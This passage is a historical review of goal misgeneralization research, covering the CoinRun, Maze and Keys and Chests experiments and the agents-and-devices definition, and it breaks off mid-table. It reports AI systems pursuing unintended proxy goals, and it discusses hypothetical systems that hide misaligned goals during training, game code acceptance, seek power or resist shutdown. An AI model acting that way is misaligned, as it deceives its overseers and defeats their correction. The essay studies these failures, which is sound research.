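# How mainstream machine learning received goal misgeneralization research, 2021 to 2025

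## What is goal misgeneralization, and why might different researchers care about it?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills when its surroundings change, but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. This happens even though training rewarded exactly what they did intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left edge of a level, gets past pits, saws and enemies, and collects a coin at the right edge. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play the game and then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The program still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

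The program had learned through reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, receives rewards for the outcomes of its actions. This agent received ten points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. RL training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. Moving the coin created a distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent trained on and those it met later. Performing well after such a shift is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization.

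In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. Getting the coin was the intended goal. Going right was a proxy goal, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but can differ from it later. Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier to learn.

An agent in the altered CoinRun levels might instead fall into the first pit or get stuck against a crate. This is capability misgeneralization, in which the agent achieves nothing coherent after the shift. Both failures score zero in CoinRun, but in other settings goal misgeneralization, where the agent stays competent, can be much worse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its partner visited them in the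 wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties. It would have received little or no penalty if it had stood still or moved at random.

Here, "goal" describes behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ through an environment: it came from an agent optimizing some reward function, or from a "device", a policy that follows a rule without optimizing anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward after the shift is low but, on average, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ), meaning that the path is more probable under the first explanation. Shah and colleagues use a looser test that also covers systems trained without RL. The system's behaviour must amount to performing some unintended task well, and the system must be capable of the intended task, in the sense that a little further tuning would bring out that capability. They state that the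 system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

Goal misgeneralization requires that the reward be correct. This distinguishes it from specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which a system scores highly by exploiting a loophole in a badly written reward. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it.

### What generalization researchers already had

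Robustness researchers could have recognised the CoinRun agent's problem at once. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) had collected dozens of cases in which a network relied on a feature that predicted success in training but not in general. One image classifier identified cows partly by the grass around them and missed cows on a beach. A pneumonia detector had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the image, and did reasonably well by combining that with each hospital's pneumonia rate. Links like those between grass and cows, or tokens and pneumonia, are called spurious correlations.

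Their toy demonstration is the closest to CoinRun. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapesswapped positions. The designers meant it to classify by shape, but it had learned to use location, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go in one direction instead of going to the coin.

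Geirhos and colleagues also anticipated part of the contrast between competent and incompetent failure. In their scheme, many decision rules work on the training data, fewer also work on new test data from the same source, and of those only the intended solution still works when the distribution changes. They called the failure of the others "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", as opposed to a failure to generalise at all. Their passage on RL covers loopholes in the reward (a program that paused Tetris forever so as not to lose) and robots that had adapted to quirks of their simulator, but it has no agent like the one in CoinRun. They also warned readers against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score, and anyone who followed that advice would hesitate to say that a game-playing network had acquired a goal.

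A related idea, underspecification, explains why the problem does not show up in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. If those predictors behave differently elsewhere, the pipeline has no way to select the right one. To show this, they retrained production-grade systems, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then stress-tested them. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, the retrained copies did about equally well on ordinary tests but varied on stress tests.

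D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut is the best predictor on the training data. Their example of such a shortcut is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. CoinRun looks like underspecification, because a coin-seeking policy would have done just as well in training, but the training levels did not favor it over the policy the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues describe both their CoinRun and Maze environments in terms of underspecification.

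CoinRun came from generalization research. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built it for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* because RL researchers usually tested agents on the same environments they had trained them on. CoinRun generates each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically endless. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, tested them on unseen levels, and used the gap between the two scores to measure overfitting. Agents overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) then made CoinRun the first of 16 games in Procgen, a suite for measuring how well agents generalize and how much experience they need to learn.

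Procgen's generator varies the platforms, the crates and the obstacles of a CoinRun level. The coin stays at the far right. One agent in the 2018 experiments met about two million different levels, and not one of them separated the coin from the end of the level. The test levels could not expose the ambiguity either, since they came from the same generator. (A harder variant in the same paper scattered several coins across the platforms, and running right would have failed there, but that variant was not the one that went into Procgen under the name CoinRun.)

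By late 2021, researchers had noticed a more general form of this limitation. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed work on agents that must cope with new environments without further training. They distinguished between benchmarks whose test levels come from the training distribution and those whose test levels do not. They argued that fully procedural generation limits the precision of research, and recommended adding factors that experimenters can control, which would include the position of a coin.

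What the field lacked was a measure to match. Its usual yardsticks were the test score and the generalization gap, which Kirk and colleagues take over from supervised learning:

GenGap = E_test[loss] − E_train[loss]

This single number doesn't distinguish an agent that dies in the first pit from one that runs expertly past the coin, because both contribute zero to it.

### What safety researchers already had

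*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out an agenda for machine learning researchers on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. It listed five problems: side effects, reward hacking, oversight that takes too many resources to carry out often, unsafe exploration, and distributional shift. It illustrated them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. In the example of distributional shift, the robot has never encountered a pet before and tries to wash one with soap.

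"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed distributional shift among the problems that can arise even when the designer has specified the right objective, a category that would also include goal misgeneralization. But it described the failure as a mistake, in which the system confidently misreads an unfamiliar situation. The remedy is therefore a system that performs well in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly. Amodei and colleagues deliberately kept their framing sober because they thought accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

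Early experiments also treated failures as blunders. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included a small world in which an agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge that shifts by one cell between training and testing. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), agents crossed five-by-five grids containing one goal cell and one lava cell. That paper counted solved grids and catastrophes separately and treated running out of time as an acceptable failure. Safety-minded researchers were therefore already distinguishing failures by outcome, but neither test measured what a failing agent had been heading for.

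That question came from a different line of safety work. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) started from the fact that a learning algorithm searches for a network that scores well on some objective. The network it finds might also carry out a search, guided by its own objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" means below, the opposite of "meta"). Its objective is whatever happened to work in training, rather than something a programmer wrote down. Making that objective match the training objective is the inner alignment problem, as distinct from the older outer alignment problem of making the training objective match what the designers want.

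Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the problem with a maze in which every door is red and the agent is rewarded for reaching a door. If the trained agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may reliably navigate to the doors or to the red objects. In the second case, they wrote, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They treated this as one route to a more serious problem, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and satisfies it only as a means to some other end. In 2019, both the maze example and the argument built on it were hypothetical.

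One of the co-authors, Mikulik (2019), therefore proposed in *2-D Robustness* to measure robustness along two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", instead of one. On this view, more robustness is not always an improvement, since a system with the wrong objective may do less harm if new situations confuse it completely. *2-D Robustness* also acknowledges that researchers ordinarily use one axis because a drop in score is easy to measure, and nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes separately.

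### Why the result could belong to either group

The CoinRun experiment provided an example of failure along Mikulik's second axis. It was also another example of shortcut learning, since the agent relied on the right-hand wall much as some image classifiers rely on grass to recognize cows. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) listed robustness and alignment as separate research problems, the first about withstanding hazards and the second about steering systems. The CoinRun agent arguably belongs under both, because it gets past every hazard on the level but goes to the wrong place.

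Papers on goal misgeneralization describe it as both a generalization failure and a safety concern. In the 2021 abstract of *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which used the earlier name "objective robustness", Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey called the phenomenon a type of out-of-distribution failure and said that its risks differ from those of the robustness problems usually considered. The 2022 paper cites both Geirhos and colleagues and Hubinger and colleagues as background. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures and a plausible route to catastrophe.

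The two readings lead to different work. Someone who sees a shortcut will vary the coin's position in training, and in CoinRun even a little variation helps a great deal. Someone worried about misalignment, a system's pursuit of goals its designers did not intend, will ask what happens when nobody thinks of the right thing to vary. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) described an extreme case for a general audience. It involves two very capable systems, one that does what its designers intend and one that pursues something else but knows it will be penalised for showing it. Both behave identically in training, so they earn the same reward even if that reward is correct. The experiments involved no such system, and a reader could accept all of them while giving this extrapolation little weight. It was also open to dispute whether goal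 misgeneralization adds anything to the idea of shortcut learning.

The two groups had some ties. John Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the papers that introduced CoinRun and Procgen. Robert Kirk, the first author of the generalization survey, commented on a draft of the Langosco paper. Yet some distance evidently remained as late as 2025, when *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* matched types of distribution shift with particular safety problems to encourage closer collaboration between "these two research communities".

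### Two hypotheses about the reception

One hypothesis, engagement, is that the papers interested people who studied ordinary generalization failures or accidents in what goals a trained system acquires. The other, absorption, is that those people accepted the result as one more case of poor generalization and didn't change their research. The two hypotheses imply different predictions about later work.

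| Where to look | Engagement | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The paper appears as the source of a distinction between goals and capabilities | The paper appears as an example of spurious correlation |
| Experiments | Researchers measure what an agent pursues separately from how well it acts | Researchers use the tasks only to obtain a score |
| Research direction | Authors change what they study | Authors stay silent about misaligned goals |

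These signs differ in strength. A citation takes almost no effort, and an author may repeat the distinction in an introduction and never use it again. Experiments are stronger evidence. If a paper reports only the average reward on levels with a moved coin, readers learn that the agent missed the coin but not whether it died on the way or finished the level without it. Counting those two outcomes separately takes extra work, so a researcher who does it is probably interested in the difference. A change of research direction would be the best evidence, but it is rare and hard to trace to a single paper. It also counts only for people who were not already working on alignment, since an alignment researcher who cites Langosco and colleagues has not changed fields.

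A methods paper that doesn't mention misaligned goals is weak evidence of absorption, because someone proposing a new training method may have views about such goals but no reason to discuss them there. Evidence for one hypothesis also doesn't automatically count against the other. A benchmark builder may use the coin task from a paper without taking up its argument, while a doctoral student who reads the same paper changes field.

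## What did the original papers demonstrate?

In each of their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a Procgen game in which two goals earned the same reward, or nearly the same, and then altered the game so that the two goals required different behaviour. The agents were neural networks that received only the pixels on the screen. In the standard set-up, an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. The behaviour was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

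### Moving the coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the right-hand wall after training showed that the agent had learned to run to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then tested how much variety in training would prevent this. They trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of its training levels, and tested them all on levels where the coin was always placed at random. Goal misgeneralization fell steeply when just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, and it fell further as the share rose.

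The researchers counted two outcomes in this experiment. A capability failure meant the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. Goal misgeneralization meant it missed the coin but reached the end. The published version reports the same agents' rate of capability failure on the training levels and their rate of goal misgeneralization on the altered ones, so adding the two rates doesn't give a full account of what happened on the altered levels.

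An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Even the agent that had never encountered a displaced coin in training collected the visible coin more often than this baseline, so the coin had some influence on its path. "The agent ignores the coin" is a fair summary of the videos but slightly too strong as a description of the policy.

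The Maze experiment has the same structure. A mouse must find a piece of cheese, which is placed at random in the original Procgen game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the original game, where it went to that corner and ignored the cheese. They also trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly once the cheese's position varied.

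A little variety in training nearly eliminated the problem in CoinRun, while Maze needed a lot. A plausible reason is that a random coin can turn up anywhere along the level, whereas cheese near the corner still rewards an agent for heading toward the corner. If so, the amount of variation in training matters less than whether it includes cases where the proxy clearly fails.

### A choice of objects, and a surplus of keys

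In both games the agent had favoured a direction or a place over an object. To rule out position as a cue, Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random spots in the maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the 2021 version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Both agents favoured colour over shape, a preference that other researchers later examined more closely.

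It is less obvious that this agent failed. The training reward favoured neither colour nor shape, and Langosco and colleagues count the result as goal misgeneralization only by assuming that the designer wanted lines. Had the designer wanted yellow things, the same agent would have generalized correctly. The experiment clearly shows that the learning process determines which feature an agent pursues when the reward favours neither, but it is the weakest of the four as a demonstration of an agent going wrong.

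Keys and Chests, adapted from a Procgen game called Heist, is the most interesting of the set because the proxy was imperfect even in training. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

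The agent routinely went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, which gained it nothing and delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an attractive proxy because the agent came across them more often than it was rewarded for chests, which gave it denser feedback to learn from.

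Keys also differ from the right-hand wall in that the agent needs them to open chests. The failure is that it keeps collecting them when it no longer needs them. This is closer to what worries safety researchers, which is that a system will come to pursue a means as an end in itself. But the evidence is more limited than for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues report the average return and describe the behaviour, but they don't give a count of surplus keys or a failure rate.

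Langosco and colleagues infer from these cases that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when the environment changes, since otherwise it will memorize sequences of actions. Some proxy must also track the intended goal in training and stop tracking it afterwards. They consider both conditions easy to meet in real problems, so they think the outcome depends mostly on which goals are easier to learn with a given network and training method. They illustrate this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care about food and love. None of the experiments tests this analogy.

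### What the actor and the critic learned

The agents in all four experiments had two components, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current position. Training uses these estimates to identify which moves turned out better than expected, and updates the actor accordingly. An agent that misses the coin might therefore have a sound actor that learned from a faulty critic, a faulty actor that learned from a sound critic, or faults in both.

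Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

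They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead it kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had always been.

This result rules out one alternative explanation of the CoinRun agent's behavior, that it was heading for a tall wall. It also means that training with a correct reward can fail at two separate steps. The critic learned a proxy for the coin, and the actor learned a proxy for the critic's proxy. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could fail in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation, so repairing the critic would not be enough to prevent this.

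The result also makes the word "goal" harder to apply. One network contained two different proxies, and the one that governed its behaviour, "move right", has no destination. It might be either a goal or a habit, and a formal definition should distinguish the two.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues took their definition from *Agents and Devices* (2018), in which Orseau, McGill and Legg sought a way to calculate how much sense it makes to treat a given system as pursuing a goal. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A network that plays Go well is much easier to describe as trying to win than as a long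 list of numerical weights, even if it only reacts to the board in front of it.

The calculation starts from an observed path τ and compares two explanations of it. For the agent explanation, the observer lists the goals that an agent might have, writing each one as a reward function R, and gives each a prior weight η_agt(R). The observer then works out how likely an agent with that goal would be to take path τ, and adds up the results:

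p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

For the device explanation, the observer lists rules d that map what a system observes directly to what it does, gives each rule a prior weight η_dev(d), and adds up the probability of the path in the same way:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

If the observer considers the two explanations equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

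P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Langosco and colleagues need only the low reward and the comparison between p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) to identify goal misgeneralization. The same method can also suggest which goal the agent has. The best candidates are the goals that make the path most probable, weighted by their priors.

Both explanations allow for errors. An agent takes one of the best moves for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. Devices can depart from their rule in the same way. Orseau and colleagues tested this on a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A device's rule could depend only on the kind of cell ahead and the device's last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules.

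When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. A system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple rule would have led there. A system running in circles was classified as a device, as was one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

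The wall-follower is directly relevant to CoinRun because a device could carry out an instruction like "move right", and the agent that ran on through the permeable wall behaved as if it were following a rule. But a table of reactions as simple as the ones in the grid would not get a character past moving enemies and saws. Whether the CoinRun agent counts as a device depends on which devices the observer admits and how much prior weight each one gets. If the list is long enough, any policy counts as a device, including the trained network itself. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

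### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues did not calculate these probabilities for CoinRun or any of their other trained agents. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, in an experiment that Laurent Orseau ran for them. The paths were constructed, not taken from trained agents, and represented four cases: a policy that reaches a goal in its usual position, one that goes to the usual position after the goal has moved, one that wanders at random unless it happens onto a memorized route, and one that finds the goal wherever it is. The possible goals were the accessible squares.

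| Type of path | log p_agt(τ) | log p_dev(τ) | P(agent \| τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual position | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust agent | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

On the misgeneralizing path, the agent explanation scored −14.1 and the device explanation scored −30, which means the agent explanation made the path about eight million times as probable. Neither explanation predicted the capability failure well, because random wandering is hard to predict, but the device explanation made it about 14 times as probable as the agent explanation did.

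The definition therefore classifies these paths as its designers intended, which an average reward could not do. But the test was easy, because the misgeneralizing path was the shortest route to a fixed square that was on the list of possible goals, and the capability failure was largely random movement. An agent that carries out half a plan, or follows a good rule in the wrong place, would be a harder and more realistic test. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues gave a different example of capability failure, a CoinRun agent whose view they had corrupted by changing the contrast, but they gave no agent or device probabilities for it.

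Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has little practical use. Choosing a sensible prior over goals is generally hard, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. The split into agents and devices also fits some systems badly, such as groups of interacting agents. In practice, anyone who wanted to identify goal misgeneralization in a Procgen game had to think of a plausible proxy, build levels on which it fails, and watch where the agent goes, as Langosco and colleagues did.

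### A definition that does not need reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues used a looser definition, without the probabilities. It depends on what a system already does well in the new situation without tuning, and on whether a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the intended task instead.

This definition does not refer to rewards or to actions in an environment, so it can apply to a language model that has only seen a few examples in its prompt. It is also much easier to use. For the CoinRun agent, one can ask whether a little more training would teach it to collect the coin. The 2% result suggests that it would, although Langosco and colleagues trained the agents in that experiment from the start rather than retraining a faulty one.

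The drawback is that "some other goal" excludes very little, because almost any behaviour counts as doing well at some task if the task can be invented afterwards. For example, a program that spins on the spot does well at the task of spinning. Koch, Langosco and colleagues had tried to prevent this in 2021 by requiring that the goal be useful for predicting the behaviour, which rules out a "goal" of doing exactly what the policy does. The agents-and-devices calculation prevents it by giving contrived goals little or no prior weight. Shah and colleagues' definition leaves the reader to judge whether the proposed goal is a natural one.

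### Four demonstrations by Shah and colleagues

The best-supported example is the agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres in the wrong order. Researchers at DeepMind had trained it for research on how agents learn from one another. The right order changed from one episode to the next, and a partner that knew the order was present for part of each training episode. Shah and colleagues note that the agent's observations included its rewards. It could therefore see the penalty for each wrong sphere and, in principle, use these penalties to work out that its partner was unreliable.

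Two further demonstrations take place in simple grids. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the monster and the shield are both destroyed. Shields are therefore useful early in an episode and useless once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, which ended while monsters remained, and then ran it for 200 steps. It kept collecting large numbers of shields after the last monster was gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes instead switched almost entirely to apples.

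As in Keys and Chests, a useful object stops being useful, but here the agent's own success caused the distribution shift. The agent survived into a part of the episode that it had never seen in training, without anyone moving a coin or changing the number of keys.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent learned continuously, without resets or a separate test phase. It earned reward for chopping down trees, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best long-run policy was to leave enough to regrow. While the agent was still bad at chopping, there were always plenty of trees, and chopping faster always earned more reward. It then became good at chopping, cut down nearly everything, and had almost nothing to chop until the trees recovered. It learned to leave enough trees standing only after this happened.

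The tree example shows that goal misgeneralization can occur even in a system that never stops learning, not only in one that is trained once and then frozen. A system that keeps learning still acts at each moment on what it has learned so far, and its next situation may be unlike all the earlier ones. The mistake in this grid was reversible because the trees grew back. If they had stayed extinct, the agent would have had no later reward to learn from.

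The fourth demonstration involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, with worked examples of a simple arithmetic task. Each example asked for the value of an expression with two unknown variables, and the model had to ask the user for both values before answering. Gopher coped with new expressions that had one unknown or three, but when an expression had none, it still asked at least one pointless question before answering. Given a sum of two numbers, for instance, it might ask the user what 6 was.

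Gopher's behaviour meets the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization. The model could do the arithmetic, and the intended goal was to compute the answer without asking the user needless questions, but it behaved as if its goal were to ask something first and then compute. Of all the demonstrations, though, this is the one where describing the behaviour in terms of goals adds the least. "The model copied the pattern of its examples, all of which began with a question" predicts the same behaviour and is just as short. Gopher is much like Dennett's thermostat, which can be described as having beliefs and desires but can be explained just as easily without them. A reader who doubted that the CoinRun agent had a goal would find little reason here to change their mind.

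Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment and saw the same failure in an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to fetch it anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. This is a milder intervention than scattering coins over whole levels, and the result fits the idea that learning to fetch the coin depends on whether training includes some cases where running to the wall is not enough.

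### A conjecture and two imagined systems

The InstructGPT example differs from the others because Shah and colleagues' explanation of it was a conjecture. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless by having people compare its answers and rewarding the ones they preferred. The model still gave detailed answers to harmful questions, such as how best to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues conjectured that it had learned to be informative, which had nearly always been the right behavior in training.

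The model did behave this way, but whether that counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the raters would have preferred. OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims during training. If they would have preferred a detailed answer about robbery to a polite refusal, the reward was at fault and this is specification gaming. If they would have preferred the refusal, it is goal misgeneralization. When the DeepMind team asked OpenAI's researchers, they guessed that the ratings would have varied from person to person.

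That uncertainty affects more than one example. In CoinRun, the reward is ten points for a coin, and anyone can check that it was correct. When the reward is based on a large collection of human judgements, calling it correct also involves a claim about judgements that nobody made. Goal misgeneralization is therefore hard to distinguish from specification gaming in the systems that most people use, even though the distinction is clear in the games.

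Shah and colleagues present the two imagined systems as hypothetical, and no experiments support them. One is a digital assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange meetings in restaurants, and keeps pressing for restaurants when its user would rather have a video call. The other is a programming system with superhuman hacking skills that has come to aim at getting its code accepted instead of writing useful code. Shah and colleagues use these examples to extend their argument from harmless failures to catastrophic ones. Their premise is that a system with a wrong goal does more damage the better it is at achieving that goal. The demonstrations partly support this premise on a small scale, since the agent that skilfully followed a bad partner did worse than an agent acting at random.

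Neither paper provides evidence for Langosco and colleagues' warning that advanced systems with wrong goals might seek power, deceive their operators or prevent them from switching the system off. That warning rests on earlier theoretical work. No agent in either paper concealed its goal or resisted correction. Langosco and colleagues also state that they neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization, the learned internal search that much of the theoretical worry was about.

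### How often does it happen?

Neither paper can answer this, because researchers designed most of the experiments to produce the failure. Langosco and colleagues chose games in which a proxy for the reward was available, then broke the link between the two. Monster Gridworld needed a good deal of adjustment. The team recalls that early agents outran the monsters and didn't need shields, so the designers made the monsters faster. Other ideas never worked well enough to publish. In one, the team expected a language model that had learned to summarize news articles to invent facts when it summarized essays, but its output was merely odd. The published examples are the successes from a larger, unknown number of attempts.

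The partner-following agent is the best exception, since DeepMind's researchers had built it for another purpose and did not have to elicit its behaviour, though someone still had to think of pairing it with a bad partner. Shah and colleagues show randomly selected videos of this agent, but for CoinRun and Monster Gridworld they lead with videos they label as cherry-picked and also provide random ones.

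Both groups acknowledged the gap. Koch, Langosco and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their experiments showed that such failures exist and illustrated some of their causes, but "do not prove that they will occur in problems of interest". They thought there were good arguments that the failures would occur, but also that better categories might eventually replace the distinction between capabilities and objectives. They asked for studies in more complex environments and a more rigorous account of what a behavioural objective is. The agents-and-devices definition in the 2022 version partly provided that account.

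The questions left open in 2022 were mostly empirical. Langosco and colleagues wanted to know which proxies agents are most likely to learn, so that designers would know which features of an environment to vary. Shah and colleagues called for work on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice and on ways to reduce it. The remedies they favoured included interpretability (the study of what a network computes internally) and using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. They also opened a public spreadsheet where anyone could add more examples. Such a list can show how varied the failures are, but to estimate how often they occur, researchers would also have to record the systems that generalized as intended.

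## How were the papers presented to machine learning researchers and reviewed?

The team behind the CoinRun experiment announced their results on an online forum for alignment researchers in June 2021. They wrote that such failures might already seem obvious to many readers there, but they hoped concrete examples would convince the wider machine learning community, especially people who study out-of-distribution robustness. In the 2021 preprint, Langosco and colleagues wrote that practitioners of deep RL (RL with neural networks) might know that an agent could fail like this but had hardly discussed it as a separate problem.

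The team had in mind the precedent of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers had used in 2016 to illustrate a badly specified reward. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the trained boat circled the same few targets instead of finishing the race. The team hoped their own examples would illustrate just as clearly how an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. One forum reader replied that the CoastRunners clip was effective largely because it was funny and easy to share, and suggested cutting the new videos to five or ten seconds.

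### From a research camp to a machine learning conference

The project began at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms small teams to work on AI safety problems. According to Langosco and colleagues, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco independently thought of demonstrating the failure, and Lee Sharkey suggested Procgen and devised the CoinRun test. The camp and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, paid for the research. Sharkey also received money from the Long Term Future Fund, which supports similar work, and from the German Research Foundation.

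Many of the ideas came from alignment researchers too. Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had proposed the Maze experiment in a 2020 online post, and Matthew Barnett had proposed Keys and Chests in a 2019 post. The paper credits both, and part of the team's work was to turn such forum posts into experiments that a conference could publish. The paper traces the underlying worry to "public non-academic discussions" from 2016 onward and states that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization.

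"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges guidance from Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah throughout the project. Shah later led the DeepMind paper on the same subject, so the two papers that established the topic were not independent.

David Krueger of the University of Cambridge joined after the first preprint. He had helped develop a method for out-of-distribution generalization and had co-written a 2018 research agenda on aligning agents with their users' intentions. He proposed the definition based on agents and devices and the experiment that varied how far the cheese could be from its corner, and he did much of the writing. His involvement shows that the topic could interest a generalization researcher, but he was already working on alignment.

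The team first presented the work at a machine learning conference on 23 July 2021, as a poster at *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, an online workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The audience was very close to the one they had said they wanted. The workshop description gave the example of a network that has learned to read handwritten digits and confidently assigns a digit to a picture of a cat (ICML, 2021). The workshop's topics included estimating a model's uncertainty, detecting anomalous inputs and coping with distribution shift. Only about five of the more than a hundred posters had titles that concerned reinforcement learning.

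Two of the workshop's seven organisers had other links to this history. Dan Hendrycks published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* two months later, and Langosco and colleagues thank him in the current version of their paper for his comments. Thomas Dietterich was a professor at Oregon State University, where an alignment reading group also discussed the preprint. In *Alignment Reading Group*, a notice to a university mailing list, Pope invited anyone interested in the reliability and safety of current RL systems, a broader audience than the group's name suggests. There is no record of who came.

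ICML accepted a full paper by Langosco and colleagues for its 2022 conference, where they presented it as a spotlight. Spotlights that year were the ordinary short talks for accepted papers, not prizes.

### The risk left the abstract but stayed in the paper

The paper's abstract changed several times in under two years.

| Date | Version | Name for the failure | How the abstract presents it |
|---|---|---|---|
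| May 2021 | First preprint | Objective robustness failure | A robustness failure that is "critical to address" |
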